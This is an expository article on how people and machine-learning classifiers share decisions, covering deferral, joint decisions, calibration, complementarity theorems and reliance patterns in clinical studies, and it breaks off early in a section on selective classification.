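# Human-AI cooperative classification: when the AI should decide alone, when a person should decide, and when they should decide together

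## Three ways for a person and an AI to classify a case

Human-AI cooperative classification is the study of how a person and a machine-learning model should share the work of sorting cases into categories. For example, radiologists decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and insurers decide whether a claim is genuine. Models can now do much of this work too. On many tasks, people and models make different mistakes, so choosing carefully who decides each case may improve the results.

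### Cases, labels and confidence

A *case* is one item to be classified, such as a single X-ray. A *label* is the category that a person or a model gives it, and the *correct answer* (or "ground truth") is the category it actually belongs to. Someone has to establish the correct answer, usually through human judgement with more time and resources. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) used the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct answer for photographs of galaxies. For slides of lymph-node tissue, it used the verdict of an expert pathologist with unlimited time, and compared this with the labels of pathologists working under ordinary time pressure.

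*Accuracy* is the share of cases labelled correctly. It counts all errors equally, although a false negative (a sick patient labelled healthy) may do more harm than a false positive (a healthy patient labelled sick).

Most models also produce a *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how probable a label is: 0.8 for pneumonia, say. The score is a safe guide only if the model has good *calibration*. Among the cases to which a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 80%, about 80% turn out right. For a yes-or-no task, Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, write the condition as

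P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where h(X) is the model's score for case X, and Y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not.

Real models are not perfectly calibrated, and researchers usually measure the discrepancy with the expected calibration error. They sort the cases into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of positive cases, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gives 600 X-rays a score of 0.1, and 60 of them show pneumonia. It gives another 400 a score of 0.7, and 240 of them show pneumonia. The gap is 0 in the low bin and 0.1 in the high bin, so the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Strong and colleagues point out that this weighting has a drawback where disease is rare, because nearly all the cases fall in the lowest bins and bad calibration among the high scores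 barely changes the total.

Calibration is different from skill. In a population where 5% of patients are ill, a model that gave everybody a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell sick patients from healthy ones. An accurate model can also give scores that are too high. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and they correct for this by using cases with known answers to fit an adjustment to the scores.

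The last basic term is *coverage*, the share of cases that the AI decides alone. The AI makes every classification at 100% coverage, and experts make them all at 0% (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*). Coverage matters because human time is scarce. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*) designed a system to sort wildlife-camera photographs by whether they show an animal, and chose a coverage of 99%. They estimated that people would then have to look at about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302.

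### The three modes

The AI in a cooperative system can predict alone, defer to human experts, or make a joint decision with them, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026). In *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024) listed the same options and criticized researchers for studying them in isolation.

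In AI-alone mode, the model's label is final and no person looks at the case. In deferral, the system passes the case to a person, who chooses the final label without using the model's output. In a joint decision, the final label depends on both the person's judgement and the model's output.

Two families of training methods use these modes, and their names are easy to confuse. *Learning to defer* trains a system to choose, case by case, between AI-alone mode and deferral, while *learning to complement* trains it to choose between AI-alone mode and a joint decision. Researchers, including the Zhang groups, have only recently built systems that choose among all three modes.

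Learning to defer goes back to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, and after a PASS an outside decision-maker takes over. If s is 1 for a PASS and 0 otherwise, the output of the whole system is

(1 − s) × (model's prediction) + s × (person's prediction),

so that exactly one of the two predictions ever counts. Madras and colleagues also allow the person to have information that the model lacks. A doctor who receives a possible melanoma, for instance, can run further tests. Deferral can therefore bring new evidence to a case as well as a second pair of eyes.

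Wilder and colleagues developed learning to complement, in which a system examines a case and either predicts at once or asks a person for a label, h, incurring a penalty c. After asking, it can predict from the case and h together. In one version of the method, however, they got better results by having the system output h whenever it had asked for it. That version is still called learning to complement, but it defers to the person once it has asked. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to the mode it uses, and it is safer to look at how the final label is produced.

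*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a March 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, instead divides the field by how closely person and machine are integrated. Its three categories are human oversight, learning to abstain and learning together. Under human oversight, a person accepts or rejects the machine's prediction. Under learning to abstain, an algorithm routes each case to the person or the machine, which covers both AI-alone mode and deferral. Under learning together, person and machine exchange information and corrections over time. This scheme has no obvious place for formulas that merge two answers given separately, which are among the most successful forms of cooperation in the literature. The division by whose judgement contributes to the label is better for comparing accuracy.

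### Two kinds of joint decision

One way to join the person's label and the model's output is to use a *combining rule*, a formula that computes the final label from the two. The person and the model work separately, so neither answer influences the other.

Kerrigan and colleagues give an example with a distorted photograph of a bear. The person labels it a dog, and the model labels it a bear with a confidence of 0.86, which drops to 0.78 after calibration. Their rule takes account of how often people label each kind of animal "dog", and gives "bear" with a confidence of 0.74. The person's mistake lowers the confidence slightly, but the answer is still correct. If the model's confidence had been lower, the same human label could have changed the result to "dog".

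The other possibility is an *advised person*, who sees the model's output, combines it with their own judgment, and makes the final decision. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight. For example, a dermatologist looks at a picture of a skin lesion along with the model's classification of it, and agrees or disagrees.

The two forms use the same inputs but need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can test a combining rule on stored answers, since the person's label would have been the same without the rule. But seeing the model's answer may change an advised person's answer, for better or worse, and the researcher needs an experiment to measure by how much.

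### A deferred X-ray with the score still showing

Suppose a system can't classify an X-ray confidently enough and hands it to a radiologist, but the screen still shows the model's score of 0.6 for pneumonia. By the definitions above, this is a joint decision by an advised person, because a score of 0.3 might have led the radiologist to choose a different label. Many engineers would call it deferral because the radiologist has the last word.

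In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object to ordinary learning to defer because it leaves the expert without help on the cases the machine rates as risky. They propose that the machine offer written guidance and leave the decision to the human. Strong and colleagues built a system they call guided deferral, in which a language model reads medical reports, classifies the ones it is confident about, and passes the rest to a person with the main reason for the diagnosis, the main reason against it, and a probability.

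Twenty people with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, tried the guidance on the 30 spinal MRI reports on which the model was least certain. They answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. All 20 became more accurate. The result is encouraging for a small pilot, but it is evidence about people who decide with a model's advice, whatever the system is called.

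Seeing the AI's prediction on a case it has deferred can lead people to repeat the model's mistake. Bondi and colleagues tested this with their wildlife photographs. They gave 198 people 80 images that the AI had deferred, and showed them with no message, a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. Accuracy was 57.8% when people saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. The drop came from the images the model got wrong. On those, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, against 50.6% in the other conditions, where guessing would give 50%. The definition is therefore right to put deferred cases with a visible prediction in a separate mode.

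In the same experiment, people who saw only a notice that the AI had deferred did better than people who saw no message, 61.9% against 58.4%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice marked the image as difficult and made people concentrate. If so, people get some information about a case just from being told that the AI deferred.

A bare handover looks less benign in medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. On the conditions where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the predictions, and 55% when the message "the model defers to you" replaced them. The gap between 55% and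 62% could be chance, but the shift towards undertreatment was statistically significant. With the message, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, up from 31% without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate anything about the patient, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a hint that the disease was absent. The model's predictions for the patient's other conditions also stayed on the screen and may have drawn attention to those conditions.

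A decision is joint if the person can see the model's label, score or reasons, and deferred if they learn only that the case is now theirs. This definition is more workable than a stricter one that requires the person not to know the AI passed them the case. People usually do know, so almost no cases would meet the stricter definition. However, people's accuracy on deferred cases may differ from their accuracy before the AI was introduced.

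### A worked example: 1,000 X-rays

Some invented numbers show how the modes compare. A hospital has 1,000 X-rays to label as healthy or diseased. Of these, 800 are ordinary, and the AI labels 95% of them correctly and the person 88%. The other 200 are unusual, perhaps because the patients have implants. The AI labels 60% of these correctly and the person 85%. Within each group, the AI's errors are independent of the person's.

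The AI alone classifies 0.95 × 800 = 760 ordinary X-rays and 0.60 × 200 = 120 unusual ones correctly, for a total of 880. The person alone gets 704 ordinary and 170 unusual ones right, for a total of 874. If the system can recognise the unusual X-rays and defers all of them to the person, the AI gets 760 right and the person 170, for a total of 930. Researchers call it complementarity when the combination does better than either the AI or the person alone, as it does here.

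For a joint decision, both the person and the AI label every X-ray. When they agree, they use that label. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two labels. Multiplying the accuracies gives the expected number of X-rays in each situation. For example, both are expected to be right on 0.95 × 0.88 × 800 = 668.8 of the ordinary X-rays.

| | Ordinary | Unusual | Total |
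|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 668.8 | 102 | 770.8 |
| Only the AI right | 91.2 | 18 | 109.2 |
| Only the person right | 35.2 | 68 | 103.2 |
| Both wrong | 4.8 | 12 | 16.8 |

The person and the AI disagree on 109.2 + 103.2 = 212.4 X-rays. If the joint decision settles a share q of these correctly, it gets 770.8 + 212.4q X-rays right. It gets more right than the AI alone when q is above about (880 − 770.8) / 212.4 ≈ 0.51, and more than deferral when q is above about (930 − 770.8) / 212.4 ≈ 0.75.

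A rule that always sides with the AI settles 109.2 of the 212.4 disagreements correctly, a q of 0.51, and so matches the AI's 880. A rule that always sides with the person matches the person's 874. As Kerrigan and colleagues observe, a weighted vote between only two predictors can never improve on both, because the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement. Siding with the AI on ordinary X-rays and with the person on unusual ones settles 91.2 + 68 = 159.2 disagreements correctly, which gives the same 930 as deferral. To do better, a joint decision has to use more specific information than the kind of X-ray, such as the model's confidence in the particular image or a detail that the person noticed. The maximum is 983.2, reached if every disagreement is settled correctly.

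Assuming that errors are independent overstates how accurate the joint decision can be. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. If the person and the AI tend to get the same X-rays wrong, the "both wrong" row grows and the highest possible accuracy of the joint decision falls. Deferral still gets 930 right, because that calculation doesn't depend on the overlap between their errors. It does depend on the person's 85% accuracy. If a handover message lowered that accuracy by 7 percentage points, the drop that Jabbour and colleagues measured, the total would be 760 + 156 = 916, which is worse than 930 but still well above the AI alone.

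The person also reads more X-rays under the joint decision, all 1,000 instead of the 200 they read under deferral. When q is 0.8, the joint decision gets about 941 right, so the hospital would pay for 800 extra readings to gain 11 correct labels, roughly one for every 75 readings. It could instead let the AI decide the ordinary X-rays alone and make joint decisions only on the unusual ones. The person would then read only 200, and the number of correct labels would be 760 + 102 + 86q, which exceeds deferral's 930 once q on the unusual X-rays is above 0.79.

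## When a team can beat both of its members

In the X-ray example, deferring the unusual images to the person produced 50 more correct labels than using the AI alone. Neither became more skilled, so the gain came entirely from how they divided the work. Many real teams divide it less well, and their accuracy falls between that of their two members or below both.

### What the team has to beat

Researchers usually write the condition for *complementarity*, which some of them call synergy, in terms of loss, a measure of how bad the mistakes are on average:

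L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

For labels, the loss L can be the error rate. *Augmentation* requires only that L(team) < L(person), so a team can achieve it and still do worse than the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) adds the term *impairment* for the case where people do worse with the AI's advice than without it.

A clinic that has no AI yet may care mostly about augmentation, because it now relies on unaided people. But if the AI could work alone, a team that doesn't beat it takes more human time and makes at least as many errors.

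The usual definition compares the team with whichever member is better overall. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a much stricter baseline, which takes the better of the two answers on each case and then averages across cases, as if somebody always knew whom to believe. In the X-ray example, this perfect choice gets 983.2 labels right, so the deferral system, with 930, beats both members but fails Ferrario's test.

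Ferrario proves that no team that always adopts one of its members' answers can pass this test, however well it chooses. With yes-or-no labels, a team can do better than a perfect choice between the two answers only by overturning an answer that the person and the AI both got wrong. With numerical estimates, averaging can also beat a perfect choice. If a house is worth $200,000, the person says $180,000 and the AI says $220,000, the average is exactly right.

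Ferrario suggests that the strict baseline, which always sides with whichever member is right, may suit high-stakes decisions. It is more useful as an upper limit, because a hospital choosing between the three modes can't always know whether to believe the AI or the person. The hospital can let the AI decide every case or leave every case to the person, so the better of those two options is the fair comparison for a team. The strict baseline shows how much room for improvement remains.

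### Different information and different abilities

A team has something to gain only if its members get different cases wrong. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to two sources. One is information. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, for example, while a driving assistant may have laser sensor readings that the driver never sees. The other is ability. Given the same evidence, a person may reason better about causes, and a model may pick up small variations in the data that a person would miss.

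*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) splits these sources more finely and adds others. People can sometimes take actions that a model can't, such as telephoning somebody for more facts before deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse. People may also judge the same case differently on two occasions, which standard models don't do. The person and the model may also have different goals. For example, one hospital tool predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical need, which contributed to worse care for Black patients. When that tool and a doctor disagree, it is partly because they are answering different questions, so the disagreement doesn't show which of them is better at answering either one.

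Rastogi and colleagues also complain that many experiments gave complementarity little chance of appearing. Some put untrained online workers on tasks that need expertise, and some ensured that people had no information the model lacked.

Hemmer and colleagues tested each of their two sources in an experiment. To test the effect of information, they asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI based its estimates on the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All the participants saw these data, and about half also saw a photograph of the house. The analysis covered 101 people.

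| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the teams with the photograph beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The photograph increased what a team could gain by using the person's estimate whenever it was better, from $42,995 to $61,970. People also captured more of that potential gain, 45% instead of 34%.

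To vary how the AI's abilities differed from people's, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people sort 15 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as dog or car. Some worked with an ordinary image model, and others with a complementary model trained on human answers as well as correct ones so that it would learn the images people find hard. Each model alone got 4 of the 15 images wrong (about 27%), and people alone got about 30% wrong. Teams got 24.7% wrong with the ordinary model and 14.6% wrong with the complementary one.

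This is good evidence that it matters where a model makes its errors, because the two models were equally accurate on the images people saw. It is weaker evidence that complementary training helps. The researchers chose the 15 images so that the models would tie, but on the whole test set the complementary model got 33.75% wrong, against 26.66% for the ordinary one. The people who worked with the complementary model corrected its errors on 22.0% of the images but lost a net 9.9% elsewhere, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

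The best mode also depends on how much information the person and the model share. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a person and a model predicting a number from ten features. Both saw some of the features, and the rest were split equally between them. The researchers then calculated the best weights for combining the two predictions on each case. These weights tended to blend the predictions when few features were shared, as in a joint decision, but tended to pick one prediction when many were shared, as in a system that chooses between AI-alone mode and deferral. The simulation used linear models and artificial data, so it is only weak evidence about real classifiers.

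Overlap is also dangerous when people fail to notice it. Amin and colleagues split the benefit of AI advice into two parts:

benefit = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − cost of using it badly.

A doctor might see a worrying test result, receive an AI warning based on the same result, and treat them as two separate pieces of evidence. In the model by Amin and colleagues, people always make this mistake. When the person's and the AI's information overlaps little, the advice still helps. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes people less accurate, and only advice from a strong one helps. When overlap is high, advice is never the best option, and the best policy switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone once the AI is good enough. These results depend on assumed behaviour, but they show how a well-informed AI can lower the accuracy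 of the person it advises.

### Eight patterns of right and wrong

With yes-or-no labels, a team's accuracy depends largely on how often the member who is right prevails in a disagreement. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds a framework around this observation. The framework records each decision as three digits: one for the person's first answer, one for the AI's answer and one for the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The pattern 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the final answer was right.

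They counted these *reliance patterns* in seven clinical studies where clinicians answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Here are the counts for two of the studies, one of knee injuries on MRI scans and one of growths in videos of the bowel (colorectal endoscopy).

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Everyone wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |
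| 001 | Both wrong, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrongly rejected the AI's answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rightly rejected the AI's answer | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Everyone right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |

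The team's gain over each member follows by subtraction. The final answer is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the person's first answer is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111. Patterns 101 and 111 are in both lists and cancel. Writing n011 for the number of decisions with pattern 011, and so on,

gain over the person = (n011 − n100) + (n001 − n110).

The same subtraction for the AI gives

gain over the AI = (n101 − n010) + (n001 − n110).

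The last bracket covers decisions where the person and the AI agreed and the person then changed the answer. If nobody ever does this, a condition Campagner and colleagues call Agreement, the bracket is zero and two comparisons remain. The team beats the AI exactly when n101 > n010, meaning that people who reject the AI's answer are right more often than wrong (*human correction*). The team beats the person exactly when n011 > n100, meaning that people who switch to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong (*algorithmic correction*).

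The main theorem follows directly from this. Under Agreement, a team achieves complementarity if and only if it has both human and algorithmic correction. If the AI is the more accurate member, human correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI must also beat the person. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough. When people sometimes overturn agreed answers, having both corrections still guarantees complementarity as long as n001 is at least n110. The most general theorem requires only that both gains above are positive.

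Campagner and colleagues also distinguish complementarity from *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. Suppose that in 260 disagreements the AI is right 200 times and the person 60 times. The person accepts 110 of the AI's 200 correct answers and rejects 50 of its 60 wrong ones. That is appropriate reliance, and it gives the team 100 more correct answers than the person alone. But the team still gets 40 fewer correct answers than the AI alone, because the person corrected 50 of the AI's errors but rejected 90 of its correct answers.

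### Two clinical studies, decision by decision

In the knee study, 12 radiologists looked for injuries on 120 MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. The published counts add up to 1,548 decisions, although 12 people reading 120 scans once each would make only 1,440. By those counts, the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80% and the team 77%. If the team had chosen the right answer whenever either the radiologist or the AI had it, the team would have been right 95% of the time.

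The team's gain over the radiologists was (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = 15 decisions, and its gain over the AI was (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46. The team therefore beat the radiologists but not the AI, which is augmentation without complementarity. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, where they were right only 46% of the time. They were right in 69% of the 67 cases where they switched.

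In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips with a real AI tool. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the team 80%. Always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have reached 87%. When endoscopists switched to the AI's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times (60% right). When they kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times (79% right). They also changed some answers on which they and the AI had agreed, and were right 245 times and wrong 173 times; a second look at the clip may have helped. The team therefore made (827 − 540) + (245 − 173) = 359 more correct decisions than the endoscopists alone and (954 − 251) + (245 − 173) = 775 more than the AI. It would have beaten both even without the changes to agreed answers.

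The table below gives the results of the same calculation for all seven studies. The last two columns show how often people were right and wrong when they rejected or accepted an answer that differed from their own.

| Study | Person | AI | Team | Perfect choice | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
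| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

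All seven teams beat the unaided clinicians. Only the last three beat both members, and those are the three studies in which the AI was less accurate than the clinicians. Whether a team counts as complementary can therefore depend more on how accurate the AI was than on how much it helped. Clinicians reading heart traces improved by about 7 percentage points with the AI's help, but the team still did not beat the AI alone. The team grading ulcerative colitis beat both members even though the clinicians improved by less than 2 points. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the researchers partly chose its accuracy.

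### An explanation or a restatement?

Campagner and colleagues present human and algorithmic correction as the conditions that make complementarity possible. Mathematically, these conditions are just complementarity with the cancelling terms removed, so no set of counts could contradict the theorems. The seven studies therefore illustrate the theorems but can't test them. The theorems also can't be used to predict whether a new team will succeed, because calculating the counts requires the team's final answers and the correct answers.

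Counting cases this way is still useful because it shows where a team loses them. It also casts doubt on one of Campagner and colleagues' explanations for the four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. In the knee study, when the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 202 times out of 223, or 91%. In the other three failures, clinicians did so about 85% of the time. The clinicians were still correcting the AI, but their problem was that they also rejected its answer when it was right, as radiologists did 238 times out of 284 in the knee study.

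The successful colorectal teams deferred to the AI much more than the knee radiologists did. The endoscopists gave up a correct answer in 36% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 9% for the radiologists, but they also accepted 77% of the AI's useful corrections, compared with 16%. Training the knee radiologists to resist the AI more would therefore have been the wrong remedy. All the studies asked clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Teams that see the AI's answer first could instead fail by deferring to it too much.

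We would still need to explain why some people know when to switch. Campagner and colleagues point to *metacognitive sensitivity*, how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. That is plausible, but the counts don't measure confidence. The experiments by Hemmer and colleagues explain more because the researchers changed the information or the model and observed what happened to the team.

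### Weighting the person differently on different cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, look for conditions that somebody could check before building a team. They divide cases into kinds, such as ordinary and unusual X-rays. On kind i the AI has loss a_i and the person has loss h_i. The team's loss lies between them:

team loss on kind i = (1 − w_i) × a_i + w_i × h_i,

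where w_i is the weight on the person, from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 means that the AI decides and a weight of 1 means that the person does.

Under this assumption, complementarity is impossible in several situations. If neither the person's loss nor the AI's varies across kinds of case, treating the kinds differently gains nothing. If one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind, the team can't improve on that member. If the weight is the same everywhere, the team's average loss is a weighted average of the two members' average losses, so it can't be lower than both.

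Where complementarity is possible, the weight has to follow the difference in skill. Let A and H be the average losses of the AI and the person, and suppose the AI is better overall. The condition that Donahue and colleagues derive comes from this equation:

A − L(team) = Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × average weight on the person.

The covariance is large if the person gets more weight on the kinds of cases where the AI does worst relative to the person. The other term is the accuracy lost by involving the less accurate member at all. The team beats both members only if the covariance is larger than that loss.

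Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors and an AI grading the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The loss is the average number of grades by which they miss. The records are split evenly between the two kinds. The doctors' average loss, the AI's average loss and the weights do not change between the two situations below.

| Situation | Kind of record | Person | AI | Weight on the person | Team |
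|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skills | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Contrasting skills | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In both situations, the team beats the AI only if the covariance exceeds (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.50 = 0.125. With similar skills the covariance is 0.100, so the team does 0.025 worse than the AI. With contrasting skills it is 0.175, so the team does 0.05 better.

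The person and the AI can achieve complementarity even if both find the same kind of case harder, as long as one finds it much harder than the other does. How their errors overlap on individual cases is a separate matter. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, in forecasting benchmarks, current models don't naturally meet the conditions on error correlation.

A team that beats both of its members cannot improve on the unaided person for every kind of case, and this can make it unfair. On each kind of case, the team's loss lies between the person's and the AI's. If the team did better than the person on every kind, the AI would do at least as well as the team on every kind, so the team could not beat the AI overall. In the example with contrasting skills, the loss on records of kind 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If those records come mostly from one group of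 patients, that group gets worse decisions while other patients get better ones.

A system that defers a whole kind of case to the person leaves accuracy on those cases unchanged, so the claim in Donahue and colleagues' introduction that at least one group does worse is slightly too strong. Deferral has this advantage over blending when the hospital can recognise the groups in advance.

The framework is limited by its assumption that the team's loss lies between its members' losses, which rules out estimates whose errors cancel, like the two house prices. The assumption can also fail for labels if the kinds are broad. In the earlier X-ray example, a joint decision that correctly settled 80% of disagreements on unusual images would get about 85.4% of those images right, slightly more than the person's 85%. Dividing the images into finer kinds removes the contradiction with the assumption,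 but somebody has to recognise those kinds before the correct answers are known.

### No free lunch from calibrated scores

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even when the person and the AI both give well-calibrated probabilities, it is not safe to follow whichever is more confident or to average the two.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no labels and counts every error equally. Two or more members each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed, deterministic rule turns these probabilities into a label without using any other information about the case. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member on every population of cases. Although this is a modest requirement, every reliable rule follows the same member in all cases, with two exceptions. The rule may do something else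 when another member gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and it may use a fixed label when the chosen member gives exactly 0.5.

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows what goes wrong. Of 16 X-rays, 3 are healthy and 13 are diseased. The AI can't distinguish the 3 healthy ones from 12 of the diseased ones, so it gives all 15 a probability of disease of 0.8, which is calibrated because 12/15 = 0.8. It recognises the other diseased X-ray with certainty. The person recognises those 12 diseased X-rays with certainty but can't distinguish the 3 healthy ones from the other diseased one, so they give all four a probability of 0.25, which is also calibrated.

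| X-rays | Correct answer | AI | Person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| 12 | Diseased | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Diseased | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The AI calls everything diseased and makes 3 errors. The person makes 1. The average is above 0.5 on every X-ray, so averaging makes 3 errors. On another 16 X-rays, the AI and the person swap roles. Over all 32, each member makes 4 errors, but averaging makes 6. Following the more confident member also makes 6, because 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.25 is.

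Each member was calibrated, but only across all the cases to which they gave the same probability. None of the X-rays that the AI scored at 0.8 and the person scored at 0.25 was diseased. Somebody who knew this could use a different rule, answering "healthy" whenever the scores are 0.8 and 0.25 in either order, and get all 32 right. But in some other populations with the same pairs of scores, that rule would do worse than both members, so the probabilities alone aren't enough to choose a rule.

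The theorem shows that a rule based only on calibrated probabilities can't come with a guarantee for every population. It does not show that complementarity is impossible, although Campagner and colleagues summarise it in roughly those terms. A hospital works with one population and can collect cases for which it knows the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. Peng and colleagues argue that learning from such data is the realistic approach, since nobody can ensure that a person and a model make independent errors. Learning to defer takes this approach.

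They also suggest one arrangement that needs no such data. One member makes all the decisions, and the other steps in only when completely certain that the first has made an obvious mistake. 95% confidence is not enough for the guarantee, and people and models are sometimes wrong even when they are certain.

The theorem doesn't cover every situation. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is reliable if the loss is the squared error of the probability, and that their proof doesn't obviously extend to more than two labels. The result also doesn't limit a person who gets advice from the AI, because they can look at the case again and ask why the AI might have gone wrong. The theorem applies most directly to a rule that combines the person's and the AI's judgments, or to a deferral threshold set from confidence scores without checking how the person performs on the cases below it.

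### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Since complementarity is hard to guarantee and depends on the baseline, some philosophers want to give it a smaller role. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody can measure it at the moment of decision, because doing so requires the correct answers. It is also purely relative, so an incompetent person and a bad model can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. A tiny gain that takes hours of extra work also counts the same as a large gain that takes little.

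Ferrario and colleagues consider someone who receives a decision they can't check, such as a patient given a diagnosis by a doctor and an AI. In their view, the patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that usually gives adequate results for that task. A record of complementarity is evidence of reliability, as are tests on outside data, error rates for different groups of patients, staff training, and monitoring after the software changes. Complementarity is "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports a claim of reliability but isn't what reliability consists of.

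A team can be reliable without beating both of its members. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, but a doctor who always follows it is perfectly reliable. A team can also beat both of its members and still be unreliable, as when two poor members form a team that is only slightly better than either.

This correction is sensible, but it relies on complementarity. A patient wants to know how often the process is right, and complementarity is a poor measure of that. The colorectal teams were right 80% of the time, and their diagnosis is no more likely to be correct because the endoscopists were right 77% of the time on their own and the AI 73%.

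The comparison matters much more to the hospital that has to choose a mode. For the knee scans, it would have shown that the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists using it as they did. Ferrario and colleagues do recommend weighing a team's gain against its cost, which they call efficient complementarity. The published counts allow a rough version of that calculation. Compared with the AI alone, the colorectal teams gained 775 correct answers over 10,580 decisions, so an endoscopist judged about 14 clips for each extra correct answer.

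## When the AI should decide alone

One way to choose the cases that an AI decides alone is *selective classification*, in which the model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the case to a person. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the usual formulation. A predictor proposes a label, and a selection function s outputs 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. Coverage is then the probability that s(X) = 1, and *risk* is the average loss on the accepted cases:

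risk = E[loss | s(X) = 1].

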